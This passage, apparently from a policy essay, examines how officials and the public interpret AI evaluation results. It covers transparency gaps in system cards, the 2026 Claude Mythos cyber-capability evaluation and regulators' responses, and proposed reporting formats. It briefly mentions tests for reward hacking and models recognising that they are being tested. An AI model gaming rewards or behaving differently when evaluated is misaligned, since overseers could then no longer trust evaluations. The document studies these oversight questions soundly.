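- When the visible numbers were harder to average, people neglected the missing ones more, although working out the missing ones was no harder than before.
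- A reminder on the screen about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half.

Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't help Enke's participants. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' game, in which players improved with repeated feedback, but the tasks were different, and Enke's participants received feedback only three times, on two tasks each time.

The effect of difficulty is the most worrying finding for system cards. A reader who is struggling to understand 20 technical scores has little attention left to notice that a 21st is missing. She also doesn't know how many results are missing or how they were chosen, as Enke's participants did. But the experiment gave nobody a reason to be suspicious. An official who already distrusts AI companies may be much quicker to notice a gap, and may even read too much into it.

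### What AI developers leave out

The average score on Wan and colleagues' transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Exame (2026) pointed out in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* that the score measures what a company publishes, not how good its model is.

The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the researchers added indicators in 2025 and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which received 14. In 2024 they relied on reports from the companies, but in 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

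However, some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model. It didn't do so in 2025, and changes to the index can't explain that. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Amazon's by only 2, although both submitted their own reports and were scored on the same new indicators.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, although such overlap can inflate a score. In theory, the company with the least overlap should have published its figure first and pressured the others to follow. Perhaps no company has measured the overlap well, or perhaps too few readers ask about it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's researchers, describes the industry as "withholding key information", but the index can show only that the information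 isn't public, not whether the companies have it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, unravelling has stopped partway, because companies can leave out a lot before readers hold it against them.

The gaps are larger for safety than for technical matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, in a review of 100 model cards (documents much like system cards), technical categories appeared in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The leading companies' cards also differed a lot in what they covered. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detail about the system as a whole, including tests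 for reward hacking. When two cards cover different tests, readers can easily miss that each omits some that the other includes.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only those for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections that explicitly discussed child safety and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluation of either, and several popular generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card.

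Even a complete card could describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) introduces a system that scores how complete the reporting of AI evaluations is, and warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing. The system can also miss results that a developer has published if nobody has added them to the database it uses.

### How suspicious should a reader be?

The researchers who checked the image and video generators warn readers not to treat missing documents as a sign of missing safeguards. This is good advice about any one company, but missing documents are still some evidence. Suppose half of all generators have had thorough child-safety tests, developers publish 60% of those tests, and the developers of the other half have nothing to publish. The chance that a generator with no published tests has had thorough ones is then 29%, down from 50%. If developers published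 95% of their thorough tests, it would be about 5%.

A missing result is strong evidence of a bad one only when developers with good results nearly always publish them, and developers can have good reasons not to. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and that readers would need expertise to interpret them. A full account of how a model helped someone make a virus could help someone else make one. Publishing a test's questions can also make the test unreliable for later models.

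Silence about a model's most dangerous abilities is especially hard to interpret. When a model can give an attacker more help, the developer has stronger security reasons to withhold details, but the result may also be more embarrassing. Outsiders cannot tell from the missing result whether the developer is protecting the public or itself. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

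Security is a better reason to withhold a test's details than to leave the test out entirely. In most cases a developer could disclose that it ran a biology test, what the test was for and roughly how the model did, without publishing the model's answers. It could also show the details to an outsider under strict conditions, as Brundage and colleagues note companies already do when they share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. A reader can reasonably be more suspicious of a developer that does neither.

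Nobody appears to have tested how readers respond to a gap in an AI safety report. An experiment could give people one of four versions of the same system card. The first would report a reassuring biology result, the second would leave out biology, the third would say the developer ran the tests but withheld the results for security reasons, and the fourth would leave out biology but remind readers that developers usually test for it. If people who saw the second version felt as safe as those who saw the first, they probably hadn't noticed the gap. If the reminder made people more worried, that would support Enke's explanation that missing evidence doesn't come to mind. To judge whether participants had become worried enough, the researchers would also have to tell them, or ask them, how often developers with reassuring results publish them.

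## What did officials and companies do after results were published?

Readers' actions don't reliably show how much a test result changed their minds. A reader can believe an alarming result and do nothing about it, or take precautions against a danger she still thinks unlikely.

### When a result can change a decision

In the simplest model, an official takes a precaution if

chance of harm × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

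If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million, she should take it whenever the chance of harm is above 2%.

In the earlier example, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a dangerous ability. A flag raised this to about 47%, and a clean result lowered it to about 2.4%. Suppose the reader is an official, and a model with the ability is certain to cause the loss unless she acts. The table shows what she should do.

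| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the loss | Before the test | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Act | Act | Act |
| 5% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 20% | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| 60% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

If the precaution is very cheap or very expensive, neither result changes her decision, even though both change her beliefs by the right amount. Someone who saw only her decisions would think she had ignored the test. In practice she can choose a stronger or weaker precaution, so a result may affect how much she does even when it doesn't affect whether she acts.

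### Claude Mythos Preview, April to May 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because of its hacking ability, and wrote in its technical post that this was "a watershed moment for security".

On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model. The date comes from a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), and matches the "Tuesday" in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting,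 so this one was easier to arrange than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

In Britain, Anthropic had given the AI Security Institute early access to the model. In City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had found Mythos to be the most capable model it had ever evaluated for cyber, and added, "We've taken action based on our findings." The article places the Washington meeting "earlier this week", so Narayan seems to have spoken before the institute published anything. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from Sunday 12 April that the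 Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The institute published its evaluation on 13 April. On 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the letter cited the institute's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. About a week later, the communications regulator Ofcom directly cited the Mythos evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services.

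On 13 May the institute reported tests of a newer version of Mythos. On 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on AI and cyber resilience. They told financial firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, fix software flaws faster, watch their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. The text on the FCA's website doesn't mention Mythos or any evaluation, and a note at the end says the statement isn't intended to introduce new expectations.

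### What the independent test added

The Washington meeting can't have been a response to the published evaluation, which came out six days later. The British talks also began before publication, but ministers apparently already knew the result, so the institute's work could have prompted the talks.

The evaluation gave readers evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a longer, 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged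 16.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 were equally able and finished three of their 20 combined attempts, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten. The difference in average steps also suggests that Mythos was better, but how much better is uncertain.

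The exercise was also easier than a real attack. The institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. On the other hand, performance was still improving at the institute's computing limit, so a better-funded attacker might have got more out of the model.

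News outlets interpreted the results differently. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos "can't reliably" carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The institute hadn't tested any hardened networks, so the article presented an open question as a reassuring finding. In another article, Quinn described the model as strong on isolated tasks but weaker on complex chains of attack. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported almost the reverse, that Mythos was about level with its rivals on single tasks and better at chaining steps together. Both descriptions are defensible, because Mythos succeeded more often on the puzzles than on the long exercise, but its lead over other models was clearer on the long exercise. A bank that wants to know what has changed needs the comparison with other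 models.

Officials' wording varied too. In its *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*, Ofcom wrote that the institute had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models, then called this "a clear escalation". The institute had described a "step up" and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. An operator who read only Ofcom's first phrase could reasonably have decided not to act on the letter.

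The institute could also credibly test models from Anthropic's competitors, which Anthropic itself could not, and it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later in April. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, cited that evaluation in his 9 July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee to show that Mythos was no longer the only model with this level of ability (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). This matters to a regulator because one company's decision to restrict its model offers much less protection once a second company has a similar one.

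### Was the response excessive?

Sceptics pointed out that the alarm began with a company describing its own product. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic, and it worked", as The Next Web reported. He noted that the security firm Aisle had replicated some of Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models, although he accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack. Aisle's search was also easier because it knew there was something to find.

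Schneier's complaint was fair on the day of the announcement, when outsiders had little other evidence, but it became weaker once the institute published its own results. Those results confirmed that Mythos could do something in a controlled test that earlier models had not done, though they didn't confirm everything Anthropic had claimed about real software.

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend in AI progress. That depends on the trend, because a model could be ordinary on a general index of ability and still be unusually good at hacking. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had "substantially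 exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

The risk to a bank depends on what attackers can do, whether or not anyone predicted it. If Mythos had been exactly on trend, officials shouldn't have been surprised, but the risk would have been the same. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, a policy research group that called for urgent action, treated the trend itself as part of the danger and pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already been a notable jump in February. Officials who were shocked by Mythos may have reacted too little to Opus 4.6.

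Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that organisations testing these models in real environments found they might still require significant human expertise. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos would immediately turn novices into dangerous hackers, but it is less reassuring about criminals who already have the skills.

The case for precaution doesn't depend on settling these disputes. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who had no part in the announcement, supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bailey's letter makes the case for regulators. He wrote that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that advanced models still seemed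 to struggle to operate covertly in demanding conditions. But he also wrote that the Bank could not assume these limits would last, so it was considering whether firms needed stronger ways to recover from an attack, such as rebuilding their systems from scratch in an isolated environment.

The institute's follow-up supported Bailey's caution. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" is more informative because, within a month, it removed one of the main limits in the April evaluation.

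In April and May, the authorities mostly took steps that required little effort. They held meetings, wrote letters and repeated existing advice, much of which would also protect a bank against human hackers. These steps belong in the top row of the table above, which covers cases where an official should act whatever the test result. More demanding measures would need better evidence. Even speeding up repairs has risks. Bailey warned that firms fixing many more flaws at greater speed could make mistakes and cause outages.

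Some of the officials' language may have been excessive, even if their actions were not. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes Bailey as saying in April that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". The joint statement claimed that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. Three completed attacks on an undefended network don't establish this, though the authorities may have had other evidence.

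Insurance Journal reported that the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct financial oversight before the end of 2026. The ministry already had the power to do this, under a regime for suppliers that the financial system depends on. In July Bailey still expected the first designations under that regime "in the next few days". The ministry had signed an alarming statement about AI but was slow to use a power that would impose duties on particular companies.

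### How companies responded to outside findings

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any outside evaluation of it appeared. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler reviewed the public record to find out how often companies act on outside findings. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

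The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the review's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company.

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. This demanding definition is better suited to assessing whether the public can check that companies respond than whether they respond at all.

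A company might fix a problem and say nothing, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Much of this work happens before a model's release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that companies test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Outside testers take part in this process too. Brundage and colleagues give examples of faults that the British and American government institutes found and developers then fixed. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody knows whether the real share is close to half, and readers can't tell a company that fixed a fault from one that ignored it.

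The count could also overstate how much companies responded to evaluations. A company may credit an evaluator for a safeguard it had already planned, since this makes it look responsive without extra work.

The absence of a response also does not show what a company believed. Its staff may have thought the test was flawed, accepted the result but judged the harm too small, or agreed the harm was serious but decided a fix would cost too much. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes could make companies respond more consistently. Requiring companies to reply to each finding, even if only to explain why they will do nothing, would also make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

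The public record shows little action by policymakers either. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. The British response to Mythos looks similar, with several official letters and a joint statement but no new rules by mid-May. Binding rules usually take longer than a few months, though, so the figure for recent findings may rise.

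### Showing that a result caused a decision

A decision made soon after a result is published might have been made anyway. The joint statement appeared two days after the institute's follow-up on Mythos, probably too soon for three authorities to have agreed on a text in response. Officials also learned the Mythos result before it was published, and researchers would need records of private briefings to establish when.

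Citations are better evidence than timing that a result influenced officials, but officials can also cite a result to support something they had already decided. In his letter, Bailey cites a specific evaluation for the claim that a second model had reached the same level. He also writes that the Bank had been focused on the subject since Mythos's release and drew on a range of sources, including its contacts with the firms it supervises. The letter therefore shows that the evaluation was part of the Bank's reasoning, but not that the Bank would have done less without it.

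In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee judges that rapid progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses, and it endorses the May statement. According to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, the accompanying *Financial Stability Report* (2026) draws on the institute's testing. That report goes to Parliament by law, so the institute's results have reached the most formal level of British financial oversight, but this does not mean they changed what the committee decided.

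A decision that followed the details of a result would be more convincing evidence that the evaluation influenced it. The institute's exercises had no active defenders. If a regulator had set stricter deadlines only for firms without active monitoring, and cited that limitation of the exercises as its reason, the evaluation would be the obvious cause. The joint statement instead gave every regulated firm the same general advice, which the authorities could have written after reading only Anthropic's announcement.

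Researchers can also look at what officials did without the result. American officials called in the banks before the British evaluation came out, which suggests that British officials would have held some kind of meeting even without it. The comparison is weak because the two countries' regulators differ in many ways, and American officials may have had private information. An experiment like the one with Brazilian mayors, in which a random group learned about research on tax reminders, would separate the effect of the evidence from other influences. If a short delay was safe, a regulator could send a new evaluation to a random half of the firms it supervises a few weeks before the rest and compare how quickly the two groups repaired their systems. Officials would also leave a much clearer record if they decided in advance what result would make them act.

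## What helps readers give results the right weight?

Researchers have tested several ways of helping officials use evidence, but the evidence was about programmes such as deworming and voter information, not AI safety. People who work on AI evaluation have proposed formats for reporting results, but nobody appears to have tested whether these formats change what readers believe.

### Putting effects in comparable units

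An official may learn that a model completed 22 steps of a simulated attack without knowing whether that is a lot. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied a similar difficulty with 191 US federal employees, most of them fairly senior. Participants read descriptions of hypothetical government programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. Every description gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. The researchers varied these features at random, so some versions of a programme did 1,000 times as much good as others.

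When a programme's impact rose by 1%, participants' valuation of it rose by only 0.33%, an elasticity of 0.33. Valuing programmes in proportion to their impact would give an elasticity of 1.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One, an "impact calculator", showed the yearly cost per person helped beside each possible price. The other showed two versions of the same programme on one screen. They repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, who also saw both aids together. The last column of the table is calculated from the elasticities.

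| | Elasticity | Value given to 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, no aid | 0.33 | 10 times |
| Federal employees, calculator | 0.53 | 38 times |
| Federal employees, side by side | 0.59 | 60 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Public, calculator | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Public, side by side | 0.46 | 25 times |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | 65 times |

An official may have good reasons not to value a programme strictly by its impact, since she may also care who benefits. But the calculator gave participants only information they could have worked out themselves, so it shouldn't have changed their answers if those answers had simply reflected settled preferences.

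The aids worked mainly by lowering the value people gave to weak programmes. Participants who saw two versions side by side noticed which was stronger but were much worse at telling how weak the other one was. Participants who had already used an aid did no better on later choices without it, so evaluators who adopted this remedy would have to include the comparison in every report.

The side-by-side format would be easy to adapt for AI. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the exercise where Mythos averaged 22. A calculator would be riskier, because converting a model's test score into expected harm requires assumptions like Righetti's, and a single figure would hide how uncertain those assumptions are. Toma and Bell avoided this problem because they could tell participants exactly how many clicks led to one enrolment.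 Neither aid addresses precision. The best-tested change for that is to give sample sizes as well as confidence intervals.

### Several studies instead of one

Pooling studies should keep readers from over-reacting to one striking result. In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues tested this at a one-day event in Washington with 55 people, mostly staff of nonprofits and government agencies. Six research teams had run coordinated experiments on whether telling voters about their politicians' performance changes how they vote, and all six found little or no effect.

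Attendees heard four presentations in random order: one on a single study from the six, one on a pooled analysis of five of them, one on an outside study from Brazil that had found a large effect, and one with no results. After each one, they predicted the findings of a study from the six that they hadn't seen.

The pooled analysis changed answers significantly more than the empty talk on four of six measures, while a single study did so on none. But when Nellis and colleagues compared the pooled analysis with a single study directly, only one measure differed significantly, the share of an imaginary $1 million budget that attendees would spend on informing voters. Each comparison used fewer than 50 people, so it could easily have missed a real advantage.

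Over the whole event, the share of attendees who correctly predicted no significant effect on vote choice rose from 27% to 71%. But at the end, 61% still thought that bad news about a politician would make voters somewhat less likely to support him, and the budget share for informing voters had fallen by only 6 percentage points. Attendees could predict no significant effect and still believe in a small one, because a study can miss a small effect. Also, because "no effect" was always the right prediction, tired participants who drifted towards neutral answers would have looked as if they were learning.

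Nellis and colleagues also checked whether the order of the presentations mattered. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, because everyone ends up with the same evidence. After the first presentation, attendees' beliefs differed sharply depending on which one they had heard, but by the end the difference was no longer significant. The researchers call their participants "rational Bayesians", which is too strong because a sample of this size can't rule out a remaining difference about two thirds as large as the original one.

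AI evaluators who wanted to pool their results would have few to combine. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Anyone averaging the scores would first have to explain these differences, and averaging wouldn't remove a flaw that all the tests shared, such as a model recognising that it was being tested.

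Readers may also lose faith in testing when results disappoint them. Nellis and colleagues saw little sign of this, as attendees' rating of randomised trials fell only from 3.85 to 3.70 out of 5. In another experiment, some American policymakers learned that financial incentives had failed to raise participation in college savings accounts. According to *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, they then showed less demand for experiments. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same study instead reports less interest in expanding the trial but more in funding new evaluations. Members of the public still supported experiments but trusted the institutions involved less, and explaining why unexpected findings are useful restored part of that trust. An AI evaluator with an unexciting result could easily add such an explanation.

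### Training people to read evidence

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with about 200 new entrants to Pakistan's senior civil service, whom it calls deputy ministers. A lottery gave each official either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays about their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed it in a workshop.

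Six months after the officials received their books, the researchers asked them to choose between deworming schoolchildren and putting computer labs in schools. They then showed them a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and asked again. Among officials who had studied the textbook, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other officials didn't shift towards deworming, and some changed their beliefs in the opposite direction from the trial's result or overshot it. The trained officials who changed their choice were those who had expected a smaller effect than the trial found, which is consistent with their responding to the evidence.

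This is the largest effect of any remedy here, but it doesn't show that the trained officials gave the trial the right weight. The summary included no margin of error, so they couldn't have accounted for the trial's precision. The course had also taught them that randomised trials are the best evidence, and the test then measured whether a randomised trial persuaded them. Mehmood and colleagues recommended the computer labs beforehand to guard against officials trying to please them.

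A similar course might help officials read uplift trials. But an official who had learned only to look for randomisation would have trusted Active Site's laboratory trial without noticing how few people succeeded in either group. Most AI evaluations aren't randomised experiments, so a course would also have to teach how poor elicitation can hide a model's abilities.

Few legislators would take such a course, which was compulsory for the officials in Pakistan and counted towards their graduation. Nakajima's short explanation of the school lotteries is a more realistic model for AI reports, and it made officials' changes in belief last longer.

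### Discussing results in a group

Discussion could help people who, like the Danish councillors, misread figures that contradict their politics. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, looked for this error among 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Each person saw a small table of results and chose which of two conclusions it supported. The researchers picked numbers for which the obvious shortcut of comparing only the figures in one row or column gave the wrong answer. Some staff saw these numbers in a table about a skin cream, while others saw the same numbers in a table about the minimum wage.

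Ideology affected how staff read the data, although both organisations require them to be impartial. In a further experiment, staff discussed their decisions, and Banuri and colleagues conclude that deliberation "may be able to mitigate" some of the biases. The caution is sensible because a group has more people to check the arithmetic but may also share a bias. Banuri and colleagues cite research on American judges, who vote more ideologically when everyone on the panel comes from the same party, and add that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers.

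Politicians may be harder to help than their staff. *Biased by Design* reports that politicians are more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce their biases, and more likely to double down on their beliefs.

Nobody appears to have tested the effect of deliberation alone on how people interpret AI results. The Forecasting Research Institute showed members of its biosecurity panel one another's forecasts, but they learned the laboratory trial's result at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. A committee that wanted to try deliberation could ask members to write down their estimates first, then include people who disagree in the discussion.

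### Reporting formats for AI

*Evaluation Cards* draws on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with 12 people in technical and policy roles. It presents a public website that gathers scattered results into one format. The website shows whether a report gives the settings needed to repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who ran the test, and whether two scores are comparable. Researchers and policy readers get different views of the same record.

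The site also shows what evaluators measured to produce a headline score. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that benchmark. Seeing this could discourage readers from generalising too far. The warnings about missing details might also help, because an on-screen reminder halved the neglect of missing numbers in Enke's experiment. But 96.5% of the results in the database lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, so a warning that appears on nearly every result does little to help readers tell a good test from a bad one.

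Jo and Wilson propose a different form, also called an Evaluation Card, on which researchers explain what ability they think a score measures and what could make the score misleading. The card might stop a specialist from treating a large benchmark as a precise measurement. A legislator would benefit only if someone included these doubts in the summary she reads.

Labels are meant for people who won't read a technical report. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, propose AI "nutrition labels" that summarise how a model treats its users and link to the underlying transcripts. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

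The comparison with food labels is imperfect. A food label gives the weight of a known substance, while these scores depend on an AI judge that agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. A parent who reads "53.1%" also has no equivalent of a recommended daily allowance to compare it with. The Swiss survey of certification labels is another reason for caution, because people's trust rose after they read about a label that didn't report the AI's accuracy.

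Other standards, such as STREAM, cover tests of dangerous abilities. STREAM, which *Evaluation Cards* lists among earlier formats, began with chemical and biological tests. It sets out what developers should disclose about how they ran a test and what the result means. A specialist can use these details to estimate how often the test would miss a dangerous model. Other readers may not use them, just as participants in Kovach and colleagues' study made little use of an AI's error rates.

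A format could therefore do the calculation for readers, as Toma and Bell's calculator did. If evaluators estimated that a dangerous model was eight times as likely to fail a test as a safe one, they could state in the report that, after a failure, someone who had put the chance of danger at 1% should raise it to about 7%, someone at 10% to 47%, and someone at 50% to 89%. Evaluators would have to defend the estimate of eight, which is probably why none of these formats includes such a figure. Even a rough range for it would let readers see how much the conclusion depends on their starting point.

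### Deciding in advance

Readers can also make a conditional forecast before the result is known, saying what they would conclude from each possible outcome. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that the test never mattered, and it can reveal a mistake before the result arrives.

Suppose an aide thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. She says she would raise her estimate to 50% if the model failed a coming test and keep it at 20% if it passed. These answers are inconsistent unless she is certain that it will pass, because her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of failure, a pass should lower her estimate to about 7%. Writing out this calculation corrects the common habit of treating a pass as uninformative.

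Conditional forecasts help only if they describe the test that evaluators later run, and if someone follows up with the forecasters after the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity surveys are useful, but they show how easy it is to miss one or the other.

Developers make a stronger commitment when they publish capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability and states what it will do if a model develops it, such as adding safeguards or pausing development. An outsider who reads a test result can then predict the company's response and complain if it doesn't happen.

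The weakness is that the company can rewrite the promise. Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reason was competition. A company that pauses alone slows only itself, and if its rivals are less careful, the public may be no safer.

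That argument may well be right, but the change makes the commitment less useful to readers. Under the earlier pledge, they could work out from a model's abilities and safeguards whether Anthropic should pause. Now they also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which safety tests of its models can't measure, so the same result could lead to a pause one year and not the next.

The old pledge still had some value because Anthropic had written it down, so outsiders could see exactly what changed and ask why. Companies and governments also need some freedom to revise their pledges, because a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. If governments had promised to take emergency measures once a model matched expert virologists on a written test, they would have had to act in April 2025, before anyone knew whether that knowledge helped beginners in a laboratory.

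If a company has promised to act when an evaluation result crosses a threshold, a change to that threshold deserves more trust if the company makes it before it knows the result. Afterwards, readers can't easily tell whether the company changed the threshold because it understands the test better or because it doesn't want to do what it promised. A threshold set in a law or contract avoids part of this problem, because the company can't change it alone.

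### A feasible experiment on AI results

Researchers could test many of these ideas with methods they have already used on other topics. They might recruit 700 legislative staff and 3,000 members of the public. In Toma and Bell's study, 13% of the federal employees invited completed the survey. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 5,400 staff to recruit 700.

Participants would read about an invented model and a planned uplift trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task. They would give their priors for the result on sliders like those in Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update*. They would also say which result they hoped for and how often they expect a developer, a nonprofit and a government institute to get such a trial wrong.

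One hundred of the staff and 400 of the public would then read a text of the same length with no result in it. Everyone else would see a result, with these features chosen at random:

- **Source:** the developer, a nonprofit evaluator or a government institute ran the trial.
- **Result:** novices succeeded 20% of the time with the model and 10% without it, or 10% of the time in both groups.
- **Precision:** each group had 100 people or 1,000. For the 10-point gain, the margin of error would be about 10 points or about 3.

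All participants would set the sliders again immediately and once more a month later.

Suppose a reader expects a gain of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and then sees a trial that finds a gain of 10. Bayes' rule would move her estimate to about 6 points if each group had 100 people and to about 9.3 if each had 1,000. If readers with the same expectations moved to 7 after the smaller trial and 8 after the larger one, they would be neglecting precision, because their estimates would differ too little between the two trials.

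| Comparison | What it would identify |
|---|---|
| People who saw a result and people who didn't | The effect of the result, apart from the effect of answering twice or reading other news |
| Gain and no gain, allowing for each person's prior | Whether people give alarming results more weight than reassuring ones |
| Groups of 1,000 and of 100 | Variance neglect |
| The same result from different sources | How much the evaluator's identity matters |
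| The effect of the source after a gain and after no gain | Whether people discount only the results a source might want, or everything it publishes |
| Each person's revision and the one implied by her own prior and error rates | Under-reaction or over-reaction by her own standards |
| Answers straight away and a month later | How much of the change lasts |
| Staff and the public | Whether the two groups differ, though not why |

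The last comparison is weaker than the others because nobody can randomly assign people to work for a legislature. Staff may be better educated, more partisan or more used to reading summaries, and any of these could explain a difference.

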